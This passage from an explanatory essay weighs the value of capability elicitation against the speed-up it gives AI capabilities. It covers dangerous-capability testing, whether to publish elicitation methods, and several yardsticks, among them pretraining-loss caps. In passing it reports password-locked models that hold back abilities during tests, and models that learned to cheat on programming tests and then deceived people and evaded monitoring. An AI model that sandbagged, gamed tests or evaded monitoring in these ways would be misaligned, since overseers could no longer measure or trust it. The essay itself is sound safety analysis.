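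Overhang can be a drawback of delay without being a decisive argument against it. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists it among the ways that restraint could backfire, because society would not have adapted to the progress that had built up. Carlsmith still thinks there is a strong case for having the option to slow down.

### Elicitation in tests for danger

In the last row of the table, the public sees only weak products, but testers know what the models could do, so people learn about a danger before they are exposed to it. This early warning is a separate benefit of elicitation research, since a tester who elicits badly will underrate a model.

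Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two purposes of elicitation in such tests. The first is to stand in for human attackers, so the testers need at least the attackers' skill and resources. The second is to make sure that the model is not holding back abilities, as the password-locked models did. The first is hardest to achieve when a developer releases a model's parameters, because people everywhere can keep improving the methods used with it, and no test team can match that. A developer that keeps the parameters secure can repeat its tests as methods improve and respond if the results get worse.

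Nobody has settled how much elicitation effort is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to match what a motivated bad actor would do, but concedes that there will always be another way to improve a model's score. It cites Glazunov and Brand (2024), who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, chain-of-thought prompting and other techniques.

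The European Union's code of practice for AI requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the capabilities of likely misusers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the code. Developers' own policies can be vague about what these requirements mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for its account of how its elicitation matches potential attackers. The company's policy tied elicitation effort to attackers' resources but did not specify those resources or how much compute the company would use for fine-tuning.

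The clearest recent measurements of the gap between weak and strong elicitation come from cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes 80% of the time.

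If a company had promised extra security for any model that could reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours, a test at the lower token limit would not have triggered it. The test would also have understated how fast the danger was growing, because the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it could use at least 30 million tokens.

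An attacker could afford the stronger elicitation. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, reported that an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Measuring this improvement costs a tester much more than exploiting it costs an attacker, because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

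McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the pattern extends beyond cybersecurity, using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They gave models larger token budgets, summarised earlier work when it grew too long, and let models submit new answers after a failure. In one condition, models received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. Larger budgets helped substantially in advanced mathematics and command-line tasks, but on a medical benchmark every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

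AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work. A hacker's program either gets into a system or does not, which may be why the gap is so large in hacking. The figures should not be applied to fields such as biology, where laboratory feedback can take weeks. But McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods deliberately simple, so a skilled attacker might get more out of the same models.

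### Who gains from publishing the methods

Once an elicitation method is published, testers, developers and attackers can all use it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues for shared practices across the safety, security and capabilities communities, and notes that elicitation can improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute. That gives testers and developers equally good reason to want the methods.

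In a July 2023 post, Christiano argued for openness, though mainly about test results and the limits of existing systems. He thought that people who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. He also thought companies were already pushing so hard that more excitement would speed them up only a little, whereas policy depends on clear and widely accepted evidence. His wild guess was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harms. When the funder Open Philanthropy offered grants for work on measuring language models' abilities, a staff member asked 47 experienced people in AI safety whether this would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive. The funder chose whom to ask, so the result is weak evidence of opinion in the field as a whole.

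Results can be easier to share safely than methods. Christiano was writing for ARC Evals (now METR). The group had just published how many of its agents completed each task, but left out transcripts and details of the agents. A commenter worried that companies would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task across all models. Governments would then learn what AI can do without customers learning which company is ahead.

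The risk of publishing an elicitation method depends largely on whether developers already know it. Developers had strong commercial reasons to discover that agents do better with more tokens and more attempts, yet many published tests still allowed few of either. Publishing AISI's findings therefore probably changed testers' practice more than developers' products. Chain-of-thought prompting, by contrast, improved tests but also gave companies a technique to train into their models.

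Redwood Research points out that testers can read the same published research as a lone attacker, so they can keep their estimates current. But an accurate estimate does not by itself make anyone safer, especially if the developer has already released the model's parameters and cannot withdraw them. Sharing a new method privately with testers first would give them time to measure its effect, and AISI already shares its work on token budgets with international partners. Such sharing is easier for an independent institute than for a company, where the people who test a model for danger may work alongside those trying to make it more useful.

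## Tests for scoring a safety technique

Anyone developing a new safety technique, or deciding whether to fund it, has to judge whether its benefit to safety justifies any boost to capabilities. Researchers have proposed several relevant measures, which differ mainly in how they treat elicitation, or bringing out a model's latent abilities. They range from counting elicitation as a full advance in capabilities to not counting it at all.

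### Aiming for no effect on capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves scores that rise with general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo set for testing image classifiers. A method passes the milder version of their test if it improves safety relative to capabilities, and the stricter version if it has almost no effect on capabilities.

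One example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model saw in training. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a team could report progress on safety after merely training a better classifier. The usual score for a detector is the chance that it rates a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal image. Even if the trend continued to a classifier with perfect accuracy, this score would reach only about 88%. A method that raises the score without changing accuracy has made the model safer than ordinary progress would have.

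The test measures performance, so it doesn't distinguish eliciting a latent capability from creating a new one. Hendrycks's list of general capabilities includes reasoning, planning and data compression, but also "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness". Instruction tuning directly improves the last two, so by this definition it advances capabilities, even if the base model could already do every task with a better prompt.

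Measurements may conflict with the list. InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, so a researcher who measured reading comprehension and translation would have found no capabilities externality. Measuring how often people preferred its answers would have shown a very large one. Helpfulness counts as a capability on the list, but whether it should is the point on which the raw-competence and usability views differ.

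Hendrycks and Mazeika object in particular to training models on people's preferences across general tasks, such as summarising, answering questions and writing code, because "users prefer smarter models". If people choose the more accurate of two summaries, training a model to win such comparisons also trains it to be accurate. They would rather models learn lasting human values, such as friendship and the value of knowledge, which they think a model can learn with less gain in general ability.

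This is a good description of what a helpfulness reward model rewards, but rewarding smarter answers doesn't necessarily make the model more capable of producing them. RLHF can reinforce only responses that the model generates, so a preference for smarter answers mostly selects the best answers the model could already give. That doesn't excuse RLHF under Hendrycks's rule, because the user gets a smarter answer whether the capability was latent or new.

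The rule is much more lenient about commercial value, which Hendrycks considers a far smaller danger. Christiano questioned whether researchers could separate value from capabilities. He argued that unreliability stops companies from using machine learning in many products, so any robustness research that works in practice will make those products more valuable. Hendrycks replied that he did not equate general capabilities with value. He wanted to control general capabilities because researchers can measure them and because they dominate AI development.

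The test draws an odd boundary. Suppose one method makes a chatbot better at following instructions, and another stops a warehouse robot from failing in unusual lighting without improving its average accuracy. The first method fails the test and the second passes, even if the second attracts more investment. Someone who holds the usability view would want to count both.

Comparing benchmark scores before and after a technique is applied gives a measurable test, but it leaves out what other people later do with a discovery. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* objects that debates of this kind reduce several questions to a single quantity. It distinguishes improvements within an existing approach from discoveries that lead to a new one. A tool for examining a model's internal workings might improve no benchmark when it comes out, then help someone design a better architecture two years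 later. Even then, its effect would be only the difference between what people found with it and what they would have found without it. Hendrycks replied that he could not name a leading model that owed a gain in accuracy to this kind of research.

He also accepted that the test's results could change. If research on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then work on something else.

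Techniques that easily pass these tests can still have trouble getting adopted. Hendrycks gives the example of training models not to gain more power than a task requires. Such training restricts what a model can do, so it should have no capabilities externality, but it could also make the model less valuable, especially in war. A company would have to accept a worse product for the sake of safety, a tradeoff known as the alignment tax.

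### Correlation across models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied Hendrycks's idea to safety benchmarks. Hendrycks was one of the team. They worried that a company could train a larger model, see its score on a "safety" benchmark rise, and present an ordinary advance in capabilities as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on 12 capabilities benchmarks, including GSM8K, and rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
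2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, a technique called principal component analysis. Each model's value on it is its capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by the safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

In symbols, the capabilities score of model i is

Cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ · Bᵢⱼ,

where Bᵢⱼ is its rescaled score on benchmark j and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. The agreement between the rankings is the Spearman correlation, which without ties is

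ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

The team analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models separately. Among the chat models, the capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results. Its correlation was 78.7% with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in 80 conversations, and 62.1% with Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The two benchmarks' correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%.

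Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. They also compare their results with the average correlation between two capabilities benchmarks, which was 67.5%. That comparison makes the alignment benchmarks look slightly too similar to capabilities benchmarks, because a combined score averages out the peculiarities of its parts, and each part usually correlates better with the combination than with another part. If 12 benchmarks all had a correlation of 67.5% with one another, each would have a correlation of about 84% with their combined score. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that level, but Chatbot Arena's is well below it.

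Ren and colleagues conclude that many distinctions between alignment and capabilities make no real difference, including the one between what an AI can do and its "aimability", or how readily people can direct it towards a particular goal. But a correlation cannot show that two properties are the same. Taller adults tend to weigh more, for example, but dieting changes only their weight. Companies that can afford more compute can usually also afford better instruction data, so larger models may follow instructions better partly because they were tuned on better data.

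The greater difficulty in judging elicitation is that the main results come from chat models, which have already had post-training. Suppose three base models could solve 30%, 50% and 70% of a set of problems with full elicitation, but solve far fewer in ordinary use. Post-training brings out most of this latent ability, and they then score 25%, 45% and 65%. Now suppose three other base models could solve at most 10%, 20% and 30% even with full elicitation, and post-training teaches them enough to reach the same scores. The rankings and correlations are identical in both cases, although post-training elicited ability in the first and created it in the second.

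Analysing base models separately does not solve this. Ren and colleagues found broadly similar results for base models, including a correlation of 64.2% for MT-Bench, and some of the best base models beat many chat models on that benchmark. This is evidence that a strong base can outweigh a lack of tuning, but it does not show what tuning did to any particular model. To find that out, a researcher needs to test the same model before and after tuning, with many attempts at each problem, as Yue and colleagues did.

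The correlation test is still useful for screening evidence. A funder who knows the MT-Bench figure should not accept a higher score on it as proof that a technique improved safety. But as Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation does not guarantee a good safety benchmark, since a benchmark could be unrelated both to capabilities and to anything that matters for safety.

### Weighing safety against acceleration

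Christiano rejected the idea of maximising a ratio of safety to capabilities. He proposed subtracting the harm from the benefit:

net value = S − X · A,

where S is the safety progress from a project, A is how much it speeds up powerful AI, and X is the harm from a unit of acceleration relative to the benefit from a unit of safety. He chose the units so that one of either takes similar labour to achieve.

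He compared a project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability with one that yields 1 unit of safety and no capability. The first is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better whenever X is below 9. At X = 4, the first is worth 6, but at X = 12 it is worth −2, which is a net harm. A researcher who maximised the ratio of safety to capability would always choose the second project, because its ratio is infinite when capability is zero.

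The right value of X depends on the units. If S and A are both measured in weeks, 1 is a natural starting point. A project that gets a safety method ready ten weeks sooner but brings dangerous AI one week closer adds nine weeks to the time available. X would be higher if acceleration also drew less careful companies into the field, and lower if faster progress now meant slower progress later, as the overhang argument suggests. For X to reach 9, the other harms of a week's acceleration would have to be eight times as bad as losing the week.

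The formula does not directly include whether a technique elicits abilities or creates them. Elicitation does harm only if it brings powerful AI closer, for example through sales or better research agents. Christiano thought this harm was usually small. He complained that people used "capabilities" for anything that made AI more valuable in the short term, and said he had seen no reasonable rough calculations to support so much concern about externalities.

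Such calculations are hard to trust because their inputs are so uncertain. Estimates of how far the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward ranged from one week to 16 weeks. If a project produced ten weeks of safety progress and had an effect in that range, its net value at X = 1 would be between +9 and −6. The formula shows what to estimate, but with estimates this far apart it can support either verdict.

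Hendrycks based his reply on this uncertainty. He agreed that the underlying goal was a better balance between safety and capabilities, but he distinguished the standard that makes a decision right from the procedure people should use to decide. Researchers have strong incentives to make models more capable, work under competitive pressure and are prone to motivated reasoning. A researcher who wants to pursue an exciting project can usually find a reason to think that A is small. Hendrycks therefore wanted researchers to explicitly aim to avoid measurable externalities, especially once many people work on safety.

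A calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose X is 5 and researchers believe that a whole class of projects has S = 10 and A = 1. For a fraction q of them the belief is true, and each is worth 5. For the rest A is really 3, and each is worth −5. Trusting the researchers gives an average value of

5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5.

The strict rule would direct the researchers to the safe project worth 1, which is better if more than 40% of their estimates are too low by a factor of three. But if X is only 2, the misjudged projects are still worth 4 each, so trusting the researchers is better however often they make this mistake. The strict rule is therefore better only if acceleration is quite harmful or the errors are large.

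Christiano thought the rule would make researchers give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He had more sympathy for a narrower rule, under which safety researchers would not build larger models sooner just to study their problems. That kind of acceleration is deliberate and larger. Waiting also sacrifices less research, because researchers can do the same work once others have built such models, whereas a permanent ban on externalities would prevent some work altogether. Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise argue that safety researchers can leave advancing capabilities to the rest of the field. The two sides largely agree on this, but that doesn't settle what to do about elicitation, which can improve existing models.

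A strict rule still leaves room for motivated reasoning, because someone has to choose the benchmarks. An alignment team that wanted to defend InstructGPT could have pointed to its falling translation scores. The wording of a rule matters too. One call for research proposals excluded work that would improve safety mainly by raising standard performance scores. A commenter noticed that this would still admit a project whose tools were more useful for capabilities than for safety, as long as its safety benefit did not come from raising those scores.

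### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

A supporter of the raw-competence view would want to measure what a model could do, not what users currently get from it. The nearest available number is pretraining loss. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(token t | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability the base model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

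In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many methods used to build modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, a view close to Lambert's elicitation interpretation. He published the perplexity of OpenAI's base models and proposed it as a common metric to inform the industry's safety standards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI then made a broader proposal that companies agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

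*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses perplexity figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI proposed the measure for pacing the development of models. To apply it to a safety technique, an evaluator would compare the base model's loss with and without the technique. Prompting, instruction tuning, RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable answers all come after pretraining, so none changes that loss. None would count as advancing capabilities, however much it improved the finished model.

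Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, a Chinese technology blog, 2026) gives the figures behind this objection, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

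A limit that barred any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

These figures do not by themselves refute the raw-competence view, because o3's skills may already have been latent in a base model as good as GPT-4o's. Testing this would require comparing o3 with its own base model over a very large number of attempts.

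In practice, a limit has to address a model's skills whether they were elicited or newly created. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

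Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress perplexity leaves out. Among open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this applied to leading companies, and their best scores would otherwise rise 14 points a year, those scores would still rise about 7 points a year under a cap on perplexity. Ivanov is unsure the result would carry over. Companies under a cap would have a reason to put more effort into post-training, which could push the increase above 7 points.

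This incentive worries Kaplan because reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems. A model that earns rewards for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. The Chinese blog cites earlier Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Treating post-training as free could therefore encourage the part of training most likely to produce such behaviour. Kaplan wants pacing measures to consider both a model's overall abilities after training and its tendency to evade monitoring.

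Loss per token is also less objective than it looks, because it depends on how a model's tokenizer divides the text. Suppose two models each need 400 bits to encode a passage, so they predict it equally well. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses are 1.6 and 2 bits per token, and their perplexities are about 3 and 4. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

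Companies could also manipulate a model's perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had deliberately obscured. Even a test meant to measure raw competence may therefore need elicitation to give an accurate result.

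Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits. They argue that a neutral third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for comparing companies. They worry more that today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap. They would also limit progress in pretraining algorithms, to keep companies from accumulating unused improvements and releasing them all at once.

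### Five techniques scored four ways

The table applies each test to five techniques. One of them, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, is not usually safety research but is included for comparison. The correlation test scores benchmarks, so its column covers the benchmark a researcher would most naturally cite as evidence for each technique.

| Technique | No effect on capabilities | Correlation across models | Christiano's weighing | Pretraining loss |
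|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Fails | Fails: reasoning tests make up part of the capabilities score | Depends on whether it helps testers more than developers | Free |
| Instruction tuning | Fails by Hendrycks's list, may pass on standard benchmarks | Fails on MT-Bench | Passes if developers were about to do it anyway | Free |
| Reward model for helpfulness | Fails | Fails on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena | Depends on how early safety researchers developed it | Free |
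| Reward model for honesty | Passes if it does not also reward accuracy | Depends on whether the benchmark also tests knowledge | Probably passes, unless the commercial effect is large | Free |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Fails | Fails: mathematics tests make up part of the capabilities score | Probably fails | Free |

Prompting most clearly shows the difference between measuring performance and measuring loss. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt more than tripled the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K without changing its parameters. Hendrycks's test counts the whole gain because a user can now get those answers. Loss does not change because the base model is the same. Under Christiano's weighing, the result depends on how people used the discovery. It gave testers a more accurate picture of what models could do, but developers later trained models to reason this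 way. For the technique to score well, the first effect would have to outweigh the second.

Instruction tuning and helpfulness reward models get similar scores, but for different reasons. Instruction tuning can create abilities if the demonstrations contain things the model does not know, whereas a reward model only scores what the model already produces. By that reasoning, the reward model is the purer case of elicitation, yet Hendrycks and Mazeika criticize learning from preferences. Their concern is what the training rewards, whereas Li and Liu's distinction depends on what the base model could already do.

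One test is how much earlier a technique was developed because of safety researchers. Google's early work on FLAN suggests that they sped up the development of instruction tuning only slightly. People still dispute how soon companies would have developed RLHF without them.

Hendrycks distinguishes honesty, which means reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which also requires accuracy and calibration (having the right degree of confidence). A model that sincerely gives a wrong date for a battle is honest but inaccurate. If human judges reward answers that turn out to be true, they reward knowledge as well as honesty, so a reward model trained on their judgments fails Hendrycks's test. To pass, it would have to reward a model for giving answers that match what it internally represents as true, which is much harder to observe.

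The technique may still elicit latent capabilities. Hendrycks acknowledges that lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge in a model and so make more advanced functions possible. Wen and colleagues showed how this could happen when a method for drawing out what a base model already knew also helped train a useful assistant. Christiano also expected the technique to have a large commercial effect, because confident false statements were keeping companies from using AI in many products. He would still accept it if the safety benefit was large enough, whereas a researcher following the strict rule would have to stop once general capabilities rose.

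The tests' results differ most for reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It fails Hendrycks's test because it raises scores in mathematics and programming, and it probably fails the weighing because it speeds up progress a great deal while doing little directly for safety. Measured by pretraining loss, it is as harmless as a change of prompt. That result is at least consistent with the raw-competence view if every skill the training brings out is latent in the base model. But the training can also create abilities, especially in large runs, so anyone estimating A for an improvement to it would have to consider the largest run likely to use that improvement.
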